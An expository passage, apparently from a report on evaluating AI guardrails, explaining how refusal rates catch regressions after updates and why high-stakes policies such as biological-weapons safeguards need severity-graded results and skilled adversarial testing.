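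The refusal rate is therefore well suited to catching regressions, or faults introduced by an update. If H falls from 95% to 80% on the same prompts, the developer has good reason to delay the release and investigate, however the prompts are weighted by severity. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use content. A buyer can also use the two rates to reject weak candidates before paying for more thorough tests.

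For some narrow policies, the two rates may be all a deployer needs. If a bank wants its chatbot to stay away from medical questions, any medical answer breaks the policy, most misses do about the same harm, and few customers will try hard to get around the rule. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help with biological weapons needs more, because a single severe miss could outweigh thousands of correct refusals. That developer also needs graded answers, results by severity, and tests by skilled people trying to get past the guardrail.
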